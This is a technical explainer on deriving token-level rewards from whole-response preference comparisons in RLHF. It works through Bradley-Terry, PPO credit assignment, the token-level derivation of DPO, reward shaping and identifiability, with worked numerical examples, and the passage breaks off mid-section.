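# Recovering token-level rewards from sequence-level preferences in language model training

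## Whole-response preferences and rewards for single tokens

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on judgments of its outputs. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. The judges, who may be people or other models, usually compare two or more complete responses to the same prompt and mark the best one. Training has to convert that single judgment into changes in the probabilities of perhaps several hundred tokens. Some methods try to make this conversion more precise by deriving a reward for each token from the same comparisons.

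Researchers used human comparisons to train other models before they applied the method to chat models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players by showing people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asking which clip was better. They asked for comparisons mainly because people found them much easier to give consistently than scores. In later work on text, people compared whole responses instead of short clips.

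### Preference records and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference record has three parts: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for "win", $l$ for "lose"). It doesn't show where the rejected response went wrong or how much worse it was. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. The researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine gives 36 records. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any method that infers token-level rewards from such records is working from fairly noisy data.

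To turn records into scores, researchers nearly always assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either response. The judge picks the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and about 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts the chance of a win.

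The formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, so the preferences don't determine where zero falls on the reward scale. The InstructGPT researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

### The reward model and PPO

The standard pipeline starts with supervised training on demonstrations. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model. Reinforcement learning starts from this model and penalizes the trained model for departing from it. The second stage fits a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the records. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people chose the best summary of a Reddit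 post, and the reward model learned to predict the log odds of their choice.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, written $\pi$, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is a poor guide to text unlike its training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) shows what happens without it: a model trained for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", and the sentiment scorer rated the gibberish at about +8.0.

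The usual algorithm for this stage has long been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the model. PPO expects a reward at every step, and the reward model supplies one number per response. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write out how common open-source implementations fill the gap. For a response of $H$ tokens, the reward at token $h$ is

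$$r_h = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})} & h < H \\[2ex] r(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h})} & h = H \end{cases}$$

The learned score is added only at the last token, while the penalty applies to every token. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the penalty for that token is about 0.07, whether the token was a good choice or a bad one. PPO therefore receives a reward for every token, but the rewards before the last token don't measure quality. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same setup, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the usual one.

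### One action or many

Text generation can be described as a decision process in two ways. In the token-level version, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The process stops at an end-of-text token or a length limit. The other version treats the whole response to a prompt as one action, which receives a single reward and ends the episode. In reinforcement learning, this is called a contextual bandit, and the InstructGPT researchers described their setup as a bandit environment.

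The standard pipeline mixes the two. Researchers fit the reward model as if the response were one action, but then run PPO, including its value estimates, token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out this contradiction in *From r to Q*.

The Bradley-Terry model carries over to the token-level process if the reward of a response becomes the sum of its token rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{h} r(s^w_h, a^w_h) - \sum_{h} r(s^l_h, a^l_h)\Big)$$

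Here $s_h$ is the state before token $h$ and $a_h$ is the token itself. Christiano and colleagues already used this form, fitting a reward for each step so that the sum over a clip predicted which clip people chose. The formula makes it possible to learn token rewards from preferences between whole responses. The difficulty is that, for any single comparison, every way of dividing a response's total reward among its tokens predicts the preference equally well.

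### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. It trains the language model on the records themselves, with this loss averaged over them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

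This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by $\beta$ times the log of the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The push is strongest on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

The original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as one action. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, that every token in a response gets the same coefficient in the update. But a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the quantity inside the loss splits into one term per token, the log-ratio reward. The token-level derivation of DPO gives each of these terms its own interpretation.

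### One wrong figure

Suppose a user asks when people first landed on the Moon, and the model writes:

> Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1959, and Neil Armstrong was the first to step out.

Suppose a response gets everything right except the year, which should be 1969. A judge compares it with an otherwise identical response that has the right year, and prefers the correct one. Credit assignment is the task of working out which tokens or steps caused a good or bad result. A reader who knows the date can do this at a glance, but the preference record shows only that the first response lost.

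Even the location of the error depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a figure such as "2024" may take one to four tokens. If the tokenizer splits the incorrect year "1959" into "19" and "59", the first token is correct and the whole error is in the second.

Now let the reward model score the response at −1. Under PPO that −1 arrives at the last token, and a second network, the critic, has to carry the blame back to "59". The critic estimates, for each state, the total reward still to come. With no discounting of later rewards, and leaving the penalty aside, PPO computes at each token the residual

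$$\delta_h = r_h + V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h)$$

and then estimates the token's advantage, meaning how much better it was than the state's value, by adding up the residuals from that token onward with weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on. A good critic might expect a final score of 1.5 just before "59", because the model usually gets this date right, and −1 just after it. The residual at "59" is then −2.5, and close to zero everywhere else. An untrained critic that outputs the same value in every state produces a single residual at the very end. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places earlier receives about 0.6% of it.

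PPO therefore relies largely on the critic for credit assignment, and the critic has to learn from the same end-of-response scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that the signal becomes more diluted as responses get longer, and *SCAR* (2025) proposes one way of dividing the score among tokens to address this problem. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) argues that early in a response, the estimated values mainly reflect future penalties for leaving the reference model and carry little information about the actual goal. That argument is strongest when training discounts later rewards. RLHF typically applies no discount, as Rafailov and colleagues note in *From r to Q*, so the argument probably overstates the problem for the standard pipeline.

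DPO behaves differently on the same pair. The two responses are identical up to and including "19", so the upward and downward pushes on those tokens cancel exactly. The update correctly lowers the probability of "59" and raises that of "69". It also lowers the probability of the tokens after "1959", though nothing is wrong with them. Pairs this similar are rare. Two independently sampled responses tend to diverge within a few words, and DPO then applies the same downward push to every remaining token of the losing response.

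### Two differences from step-level numeric feedback

Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply when every step receives a numeric reward, as in a game that updates its score continuously. For text, the equivalent is step-level numeric feedback, where a person, a checker or an environment gives a number for each step of a response. A whole-response preference differs in two ways that are easy to confuse. It applies to the whole response instead of each step, and it is a comparison between responses instead of a number.

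One is the unit of judgment, a verdict on the whole against a verdict on each step. The other is the form of the verdict, a comparison against a number. They can vary independently:

| | Comparison | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response or episode | A judge picks the better of two responses | A program checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0 |
| Part of it | A judge picks the better of two short clips | A person or checker scores each step |

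The setup in the upper right cell is now common in mathematics and coding, where, according to a survey by Wang and colleagues, training can use a check of the answer instead of a learned reward model. The check provides a numeric reward, but the whole credit assignment problem remains, because the reward doesn't show how much each token contributed. The survey separates outcome rewards, which arrive only at the end of the response, from process rewards, which arrive at the end of each reasoning step.

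Apart from the credit assignment problem, comparisons lose information because they only rank a response relative to its rival, so a preferred response can still contain a bad step. In the Moon landing example, suppose the rival response had given the year as 1959 and also named the wrong astronaut. The response with one error would then be preferred, and DPO would push up all of its tokens, including "59", wherever they did not cancel against the rival's. A numeric score for the step containing the date would have been low with either rival.

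Christiano and colleagues tested both differences in simulated control tasks, where they could check the true reward. To compare the two forms of feedback, they fitted one reward function to comparisons of clips and another to the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there varied widely in scale, which made the totals hard to predict. Neither form worked consistently better on Atari. They also tried single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and people needed some time just to understand a very short clip. Neither result suggests that finer or more numerical feedback is always better.

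With 700 comparisons, their method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all the robot tasks. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons it did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier. The Atari results were mixed, and on Space Invaders and Breakout training on comparisons never matched training on the true reward. These results are encouraging for recovering step rewards from coarser judgments, but the clips lasted only a second or two, while a judge of language model outputs may be comparing whole essays.

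Zhong and colleagues note that effective token-wise feedback on conversations is difficult to collect, and it is not obvious how a judge would rate "19" on its own. Recovering token rewards from existing comparisons is appealing because it avoids the need for such feedback. One comparison cannot locate an error, but across many thousands, wrong dates should turn up more often in rejected responses than in preferred ones. A model fitted to all the comparisons at once may therefore learn to give lower rewards to the tokens that make those dates wrong.

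Recovering token rewards gives every token a number, which the preference record lacked, but it adds no new judgment. The numbers come entirely from the original comparisons, the Bradley-Terry assumption and whatever the model generalizes from one record to another. They close both differences only if "59" receives a lower reward than the harmless tokens around it and the size of that reward means something beyond the one comparison that the response lost.

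## How DPO assigns a reward to every token

The DPO loss can be split into one log-ratio reward per token by arithmetic alone, but that doesn't show that each reward measures its token's quality. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues justified that interpretation by rederiving DPO in the token-level decision process. They found that, for the best possible model, a token's log-ratio reward equals any reward the token earns plus the change it makes in the value of the state. Zhong and colleagues derived the same token reward independently at about the same time.

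### The whole-response derivation

The original 2023 derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the best model for whole responses. For any reward $r(x,y)$, the model that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward responses. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

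$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both responses in a preference record answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels in the reward difference used by the Bradley-Terry model. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the language model being trained gives the DPO loss.

This argument can't simply be repeated for each token. The best model's probability for a complete response depends only on that response's reward, because nothing follows it. But the best model may favor a token either because the token itself earns reward or because it makes a good ending more likely. The token-level derivation has to account for future reward to separate these two reasons.

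### Soft values and the Bellman equation

The soft value $V^*(s)$ of a state is the highest expected total of future rewards, minus penalties, that any model can achieve from there. At a terminal state, where the text has ended, it is zero. The penalty for choosing token $a$ is $\beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$. Rafailov and colleagues count the reference model's part of this as if it were reward, which gives the soft Q-value of a token:

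$$Q^*(s_h, a_h) = r(s_h, a_h) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h) + V^*(s_{h+1})$$

This is a Bellman equation, meaning one that ties the value of a choice to the value of the state it leads to. The rest of the penalty, $\beta \log \pi$, depends on how the model spreads its probability in the current state. The best model therefore maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

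and the solution is a softmax of the Q-values:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\!\big(Q^*(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

We can check this by writing $Q^*$ as $V^* + \beta \log \pi^*$. The objective becomes $V^*(s)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, $V^*(s)$ approaches the ordinary maximum of the Q-values, which is why these values are called soft.

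### Solving for the reward

The Bellman equation usually serves to compute Q-values from known rewards. Rafailov and colleagues run it backwards:

$$r(s_h, a_h) = Q^*(s_h, a_h) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h) - V^*(s_{h+1})$$

The softmax says that $Q^*(s_h, a_h) = V^*(s_h) + \beta \log \pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives the central result:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} = r(s_h, a_h) + V^*(s_{h+1}) - V^*(s_h)$$

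The right-hand side has the same form as the residual that PPO computes at each token, but with exact soft values in place of the critic's estimates. In the Moon landing example, the value is 1.5 just before "59" and −1 just after it, so the token's log-ratio reward is −2.5. With $\beta = 1$, the best model gives "59" about 8% of the probability that the reference model gives it. Anyone who has the trained and reference models can compute the log-ratio from their probabilities, without a critic. It equals the true change in value only if training has found the best model.

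Adding up the equation over a whole response makes it telescope. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the terminal value is zero, so only the value of the prompt $s_1$ is left:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - V^*(s_1)$$

Two responses to the same prompt share $V^*(s_1)$, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry comparison. It equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, which canceled in the same way in the sequence-level derivation. The token-level derivation therefore gives the same loss, and a model trained with DPO in 2023 already had these token rewards.

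The sum telescopes only because appending a token always produces the same next state. Zhong and colleagues also write the sum for a process with random transitions. It then has an extra term, which adds up the differences between the expected value of the next state and the value of the state that actually occurred. This term is zero for ordinary text generation. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, believe that the DPO objective is unsuitable for random transitions without further changes. This is a problem for an extension that Rafailov and colleagues propose, to multi-turn conversations and web-browsing agents, because the model's tokens don't determine what a user replies or what a search returns.

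### Two tokens, four responses

As a small example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, every response is two tokens long, the reference model gives each token a probability of one half, and $\beta = 1$. The response AA earns a reward of 2 at its last token, and the other three responses earn nothing.

The calculation starts at the end. After a first A, the soft value is the log of the average of $e^2$ and $e^0$, which is 1.434. After a first B there is nothing left to win, and the value is 0. At the start, the value is the log of the average of $e^{1.434}$ and $e^0$, which is 0.954. The central equation then gives every token its log-ratio reward:

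| Response | True reward | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.479 | 0.566 | 1.05 |
| AB | 0 | 0.479 | −1.434 | −0.95 |
| BA | 0 | −0.954 | 0 | −0.95 |
| BB | 0 | −0.954 | 0 | −0.95 |

Each sequence's total is its true reward minus 0.954, so AA correctly beats each of the others by exactly 2. The first A earns no reward of its own but still gets 0.479 because it keeps AA possible. B gets −0.954 at the start and −1.434 after an A, when AA is only one token away. After a first B, the second token can't change the true reward, so both A and B get zero. A token's log-ratio reward therefore depends heavily on the tokens before it.

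The best model picks A first with probability 81%, and picks A again with probability 88%. Its average reward is 1.42 and its KL penalty is 0.47. The difference is the starting value, 0.954.

The log-ratio rewards in the table give nearly half the credit to the first A, although all 2 points of the true reward came at the second. Crediting the first A is useful for training, because a model that never starts with A can't reach AA. A log-ratio reward shows how much a token changed the prospect of earning reward, and other token rewards with the same totals would have predicted the same preferences.

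### Advantages and running totals

In reinforcement learning terms, the log-ratio reward is exactly an advantage (the Q-value minus the state's value) only if the Q-value leaves out the reference term. The equations above include that term, so $Q^* - V^*$ equals $\beta \log \pi^*$, without the division by the reference model. Xie and colleagues leave the term out of the Q-value and use it as a weight when they compute a state's value. The state values stay the same, but the Q-value becomes $r(s_h,a_h) + V^*(s_{h+1})$, and subtracting $V^*(s_h)$ gives the log-ratio reward exactly. For the first A, their Q-value is 1.434 and the advantage is 0.479. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) proves both versions and shows that they lead to the same best model.

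If we stop the telescoping sum partway through a response, the log-ratio rewards of the tokens so far add up to the true rewards earned so far, plus the current soft value, minus the soft value of the prompt. When the true reward arrives only at the end, as in the standard pipeline, this running total equals the change in soft value since the prompt. After the first A, the soft value has risen from 0.954 to 1.434, so the running total is 0.479.

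*Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) applies this in practice by comparing a small model before and after tuning. The method computes the difference in log-probability for each token and uses the running total to decide which partial responses a larger model should continue. The paper argues that the running total is a reliable guide to long-term value in this setting because it already includes future reward. This is its response to the usual objection that a search keeping only the best partial results is short-sighted.

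### Logits and the free shift

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The best model's probabilities are a softmax of $Q^*/\beta$, so $\beta$ times its logits equal the soft Q-values up to an unknown shift in each state. DPO does not determine this shift because its training loss depends only on the probabilities, which stay the same when the same number is added to every logit in a state.

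In the two-token example, the correct Q-values after a first A are 1.307 and −0.693. Logits of 0 and −2 give the same probabilities, but reading them as Q-values would give the state a value of 0.127 instead of 1.434. The Bellman equation would then assign a reward of 1.307 to the first A and 0.693 to the second, which still total 2. Shifts of this kind are examples of potential-based shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state to each reward without changing the optimal policy.

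Clavier and colleagues ran into this problem while adapting Q-learning, which trains Q-values directly, to language models. The natural starting point is the reference model's logits. When all rewards are zero, the reference model is already optimal, so training should not change it. But they show that even then the raw logits generally don't satisfy the Bellman equation. The implied state values change from one token to the next for reasons unrelated to reward, which makes the training loss greater than zero. They solve this by subtracting the reference model's logits and state values, so that only departures from the reference model count.

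The log-ratio reward avoids the problem because it uses only normalized probabilities, which don't change when the same constant is added to every logit. The two models' probabilities give the change in value that a token caused, but not the absolute value of a state, because they don't determine that constant.

### The one-to-one lemma and Theorem 1

Rafailov and colleagues support the derivation with two formal results. In Lemma 1, they prove that reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in the token-level process. Given a Q-function, the inverted Bellman equation yields its reward. Conversely, if two different reward functions had the same Q-function, we could work backwards from the ends of responses to the first place where the rewards differ. The rewards after that place are identical, so the next state has the same value under both functions. The Q-values at that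 place must then differ, which is a contradiction.

This proof assumes that text forms a tree, in which a model can never return to an earlier state. This holds because every new token makes the text longer. Unlike earlier work on inverting the Bellman equation, the proof doesn't require a discount on future rewards.

The lemma implies that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) restates this as a proposition and uses it to build a method for training on reasoning steps. The claim is weaker than it may sound because it also applies to untrained models, and Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved. The lemma also concerns Q-functions, and a model's probabilities are compatible with many of them because of the free shift.

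According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), later work extends the idea to models trained only to predict the next token, without preference data. It shows that the logits of such a model also represent an optimal Q-function, and derives an "endogenous reward" from them. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations, which is a strong assumption for ordinary text.

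Theorem 1 concerns what DPO can represent. Two token rewards count as equivalent if they differ only by potential-based shaping. For any reference model and any $\beta > 0$, the theorem says that every class of equivalent rewards consistent with the Bradley-Terry model contains one of the form

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

The theorem also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses. The 2023 paper had a similar theorem for whole responses, in which two rewards were equivalent if they differed by a function of the prompt. The token-level version allows rewards to differ by a function of every state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such changes do not affect the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues add that they do not affect the predicted preferences either, by the same telescoping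 argument.

The theorem requires both responses to start from the same prompt and end in a terminal state with a value of zero. Pairs of complete responses to one prompt meet both conditions. If a judge compared passages cut from the middle of longer texts, the values at the start and end of each passage would stay in the formula. Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments compared short clips in this way, so the DPO argument wouldn't apply to them unchanged.

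The theorem guarantees that restricting the reward to a log-ratio doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences, but not that training on a few thousand records will find the right one. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that DPO always fits the optimal advantage for some reward, and that the training data determine how close this is to the advantage for the true one. They consider it largely an open empirical question whether DPO does better than fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning.

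### Bellman errors during training

The equations so far describe the best model, and training produces something short of it. Xie and colleagues give a version that holds for any model. Take any function $f(s,a)$ that gives each token a score, let $\pi_f$ be the model that reweights the reference model by $\exp(f/\beta)$, and let $V_f$ be the resulting soft values. The Bellman error at a token is the amount by which its score exceeds what the Bellman equation requires, $f(s_h,a_h) - r(s_h,a_h) - V_f(s_{h+1})$. For every response,

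$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_f(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V_f(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(\text{Bellman error at token } h\big)$$

Suppose $f$ is zero everywhere before training, so the model equals the reference model. In the two-token example, the response AA then has a Bellman error of −2 at its second token, which cancels the reward of 2 and leaves the log-ratio at zero. As training fits the log-ratios to the preferences, it has to remove errors like this one. Xie and colleagues therefore describe DPO as implicitly approximating the optimal Q-function, and use the result to design a variant of DPO that explores new responses.

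The formula also shows that the loss can correct only the sum of the errors over a response, so an overestimate at one token can cancel an underestimate at another. In the Moon landing example, a model could assign too low a reward to "July" and too high a reward to "59" and still predict that comparison correctly.

### Summaries with planted errors

Rafailov and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, and the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. In their main example, the writer of a post had told an interviewer they expected a salary between $38,000 and $45,000, and received an offer of $38,000. The researchers planted two errors in a copy of a correct summary, changing the offer to "250k" and the entry-level position to a "management position". They then colored each token by its log-ratio reward.

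Both errors stood out in the coloring, while the other tokens kept similar rewards in the two versions. The tokens between the errors also had reasonable values, even though the text before them already contained a wrong salary. An advantage should behave this way, because it assigns the penalty for a mistake to the token that introduces it. The researchers report that DPO also identified the erroneous tokens in the appendix's other examples, which include a runner's summary with an invented "busted knee" and a camera question with an out-of-place "iPhone".

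Rafailov and colleagues describe the test as only qualitative and call for a larger study. They set no threshold for a correct identification and report no success rate over many summaries. Planted errors are also unusually easy to spot. A salary of $250,000 is a very improbable continuation of that post, and for improbable tokens a tiny change in probability can produce a large log-ratio. A stricter test would include words that are equally surprising but correct.

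Later examples are less clear-cut. The thesis *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair of responses in which DPO gave lower rewards to several wrong tokens, such as an incorrect "13", but nearly uniform rewards to everything else. This is again a single example, and the thesis uses it to motivate a competing method. *Se-DPO* (August 2026) tracked the size of token rewards through a training run. The ranking of tokens by reward size moved steadily toward the final ranking, but the top 20% at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end, so which tokens look most important depends on when training stops.

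*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) provides a more quantitative test by comparing a model's token probabilities with and without information about a user in the prompt. When two texts differed in a few words, the probabilities changed most on those words, measured in standard deviations. This suggests that log-ratios between two related models can be well localized. But it can't show that preference training produces this localization, because the models were instructed through a prompt and not trained with DPO for this purpose.

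### Beam search

The derivation also implies that searching for high reward with a separate value network is equivalent to searching for likely text under a DPO model, provided that DPO has found the best model. Suppose a search looks several tokens ahead for the continuation with the highest reward, counting the reference term and the soft value of the state where it stops. Substituting the central equation makes the values telescope again, leaving $\beta$ times the log-probability of the continuation under the best model, plus a constant.

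Beam search looks for likely text by repeatedly extending a fixed number of partial responses by one token and keeping the most probable results. Rafailov and colleagues ran it on DPO models trained with three values of $\beta$, using 256 held-out prompts from the Reddit data, and had GPT-4 compare the output with the summaries people had preferred. Keeping five beams instead of one raised win rates by 10 to 15%, about as much as published methods gained by training a separate value function to guide the search.

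With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign of over-optimization, in which a search finds text whose learned reward is too high. Both parts of the result are consistent with a DPO model containing a usable but imperfect reward. They are weaker evidence about individual tokens, because beam search can also help language models without preference training. The experiment compared beam widths on the same DPO models, so it doesn't separate this general benefit from the effect of preference training.

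### Why likelihoods fall

One might expect DPO to make preferred responses more likely. In practice, researchers often find that preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, with the rejected ones falling faster. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with an identity. If tokens are drawn from the reference model, the average log-ratio reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

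A KL divergence is never negative, so the average starts at zero, when the two models are the same, and falls below zero once they differ. In the two-token example, the four responses average −0.45, even though the best model makes AA almost three times as likely as before.

The identity covers typical output of the reference model. Preferred responses may be an exception, as AA is, but a common recipe makes them typical by first training the reference model on them alone. Their average log-ratio should then fall too. In the Reddit experiment with this recipe, the rewards of preferred and rejected responses both declined while the gap between them grew. Without the supervised stage, the rewards showed little trend, and those of preferred responses stayed above zero.

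This explains the direction of the change on average, but probably not the whole phenomenon. The identity covers everything the reference model might write, and a dataset contains only a small sample of that. A model could therefore raise the probability of every preferred response in the data and lower the probability of text outside it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists the reference-model explanation alongside several others, including limited model capacity and pairs of very similar responses.

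*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses theory and experiments to trace the decline in the preferred response's probability mainly to records in which the preferred and rejected responses have similar internal representations. Filtering out these records prevented the worst results. In the worst cases, the lost probability went to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it refuse less. We can't predict where the probability will go from an average over the reference model's output.

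The decline can also persist. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. With a modified loss, the figure was 4.21%, so the choice of loss matters as well as the choice of reference model.

Zero is therefore a poor dividing line between good and bad tokens when reading rewards from a DPO model. Most tokens in a preferred response can have negative log-ratio rewards even when the response's total reward is much higher than that of the rejected one. A reward of −0.3 for "69" in the correct Moon landing answer would be hard to interpret without knowing that "59" had received −2.5.

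## Where the DPO token reward is ambiguous or wrong

Preferences leave more than the zero point of a DPO token reward undetermined. Even unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly wouldn't show which token made a response worse. DPO settles this by convention. Real training sets are also small, and a network trained on them can give rewards that are wrong even by that convention.

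### Equal totals, different blame

Even if we had enough comparisons to know every preference probability exactly, we would know only the total reward of each response, up to a constant shared by all responses to the same prompt, and nothing about how that total divides among the response's tokens.

Take two token rewards, $r$ and $r'$, that have the same total for every response to a prompt. At each state, let $\Phi$ be the difference between them accumulated so far:

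$$\Phi(s_h) = \sum_{j<h} \big(r'(s_j,a_j) - r(s_j,a_j)\big)$$

Every prefix is its own state and only one sequence of tokens leads to it, so this sum has one definite value in each state. It is zero at the prompt, before the first token, and zero at the end, because the totals agree. Moving ahead by one token gives

$$r'(s_h,a_h) = r(s_h,a_h) + \Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)$$

which is the definition of potential-based shaping. If the totals differ by a constant, subtracting that constant from $\Phi$ everywhere brings it back to zero at the end.

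Shaping also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged if $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every response. Every token except the last can therefore have any reward, as long as the last token's reward offsets the changes to the others.

All these rewards lead to the same best model, because that model depends only on the differences between total rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 result is broader in that it covers every decision process, but it concerns ordinary reinforcement learning without the KL penalty.

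In the two-token example, AA is worth 2 and the other responses are worth nothing. Here are three token rewards that predict exactly the same preferences:

| Token reward | First A | A after A | B after A | First B | Either token after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split of AA | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.479 | 0.566 | −1.434 | −0.954 | 0 |

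The three methods assign different rewards to the tokens in AB. Putting all the reward on the last token gives both tokens a reward of 0. The equal split gives the first A a reward of 1 in both AA and AB, so the B in AB must get −1 to bring the total back to zero. DPO penalizes that B more heavily and also penalizes a first B, which the other two methods leave at zero.

Other potentials fit the preferences equally well but give misleading token rewards. Setting the potential to −3 after a first A gives that A a reward of −3, followed by 5 for a second A or 3 for a B. These rewards still predict every preference correctly, but they penalize the first A, which the best response needs, and reward the B that rules that response out. In the Moon landing example, a potential of 2.5 after "1959" would raise the reward of "59" from −2.5 to zero and move the whole penalty to the next token.

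### The same problem in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from observed behavior, studied this ambiguity before DPO existed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that they know an agent's choice probabilities exactly and that the agent maximizes expected reward plus an entropy bonus, which plays the role of DPO's KL penalty. They prove that any function of the state can serve as the agent's value function, and that each choice gives exactly one reward.

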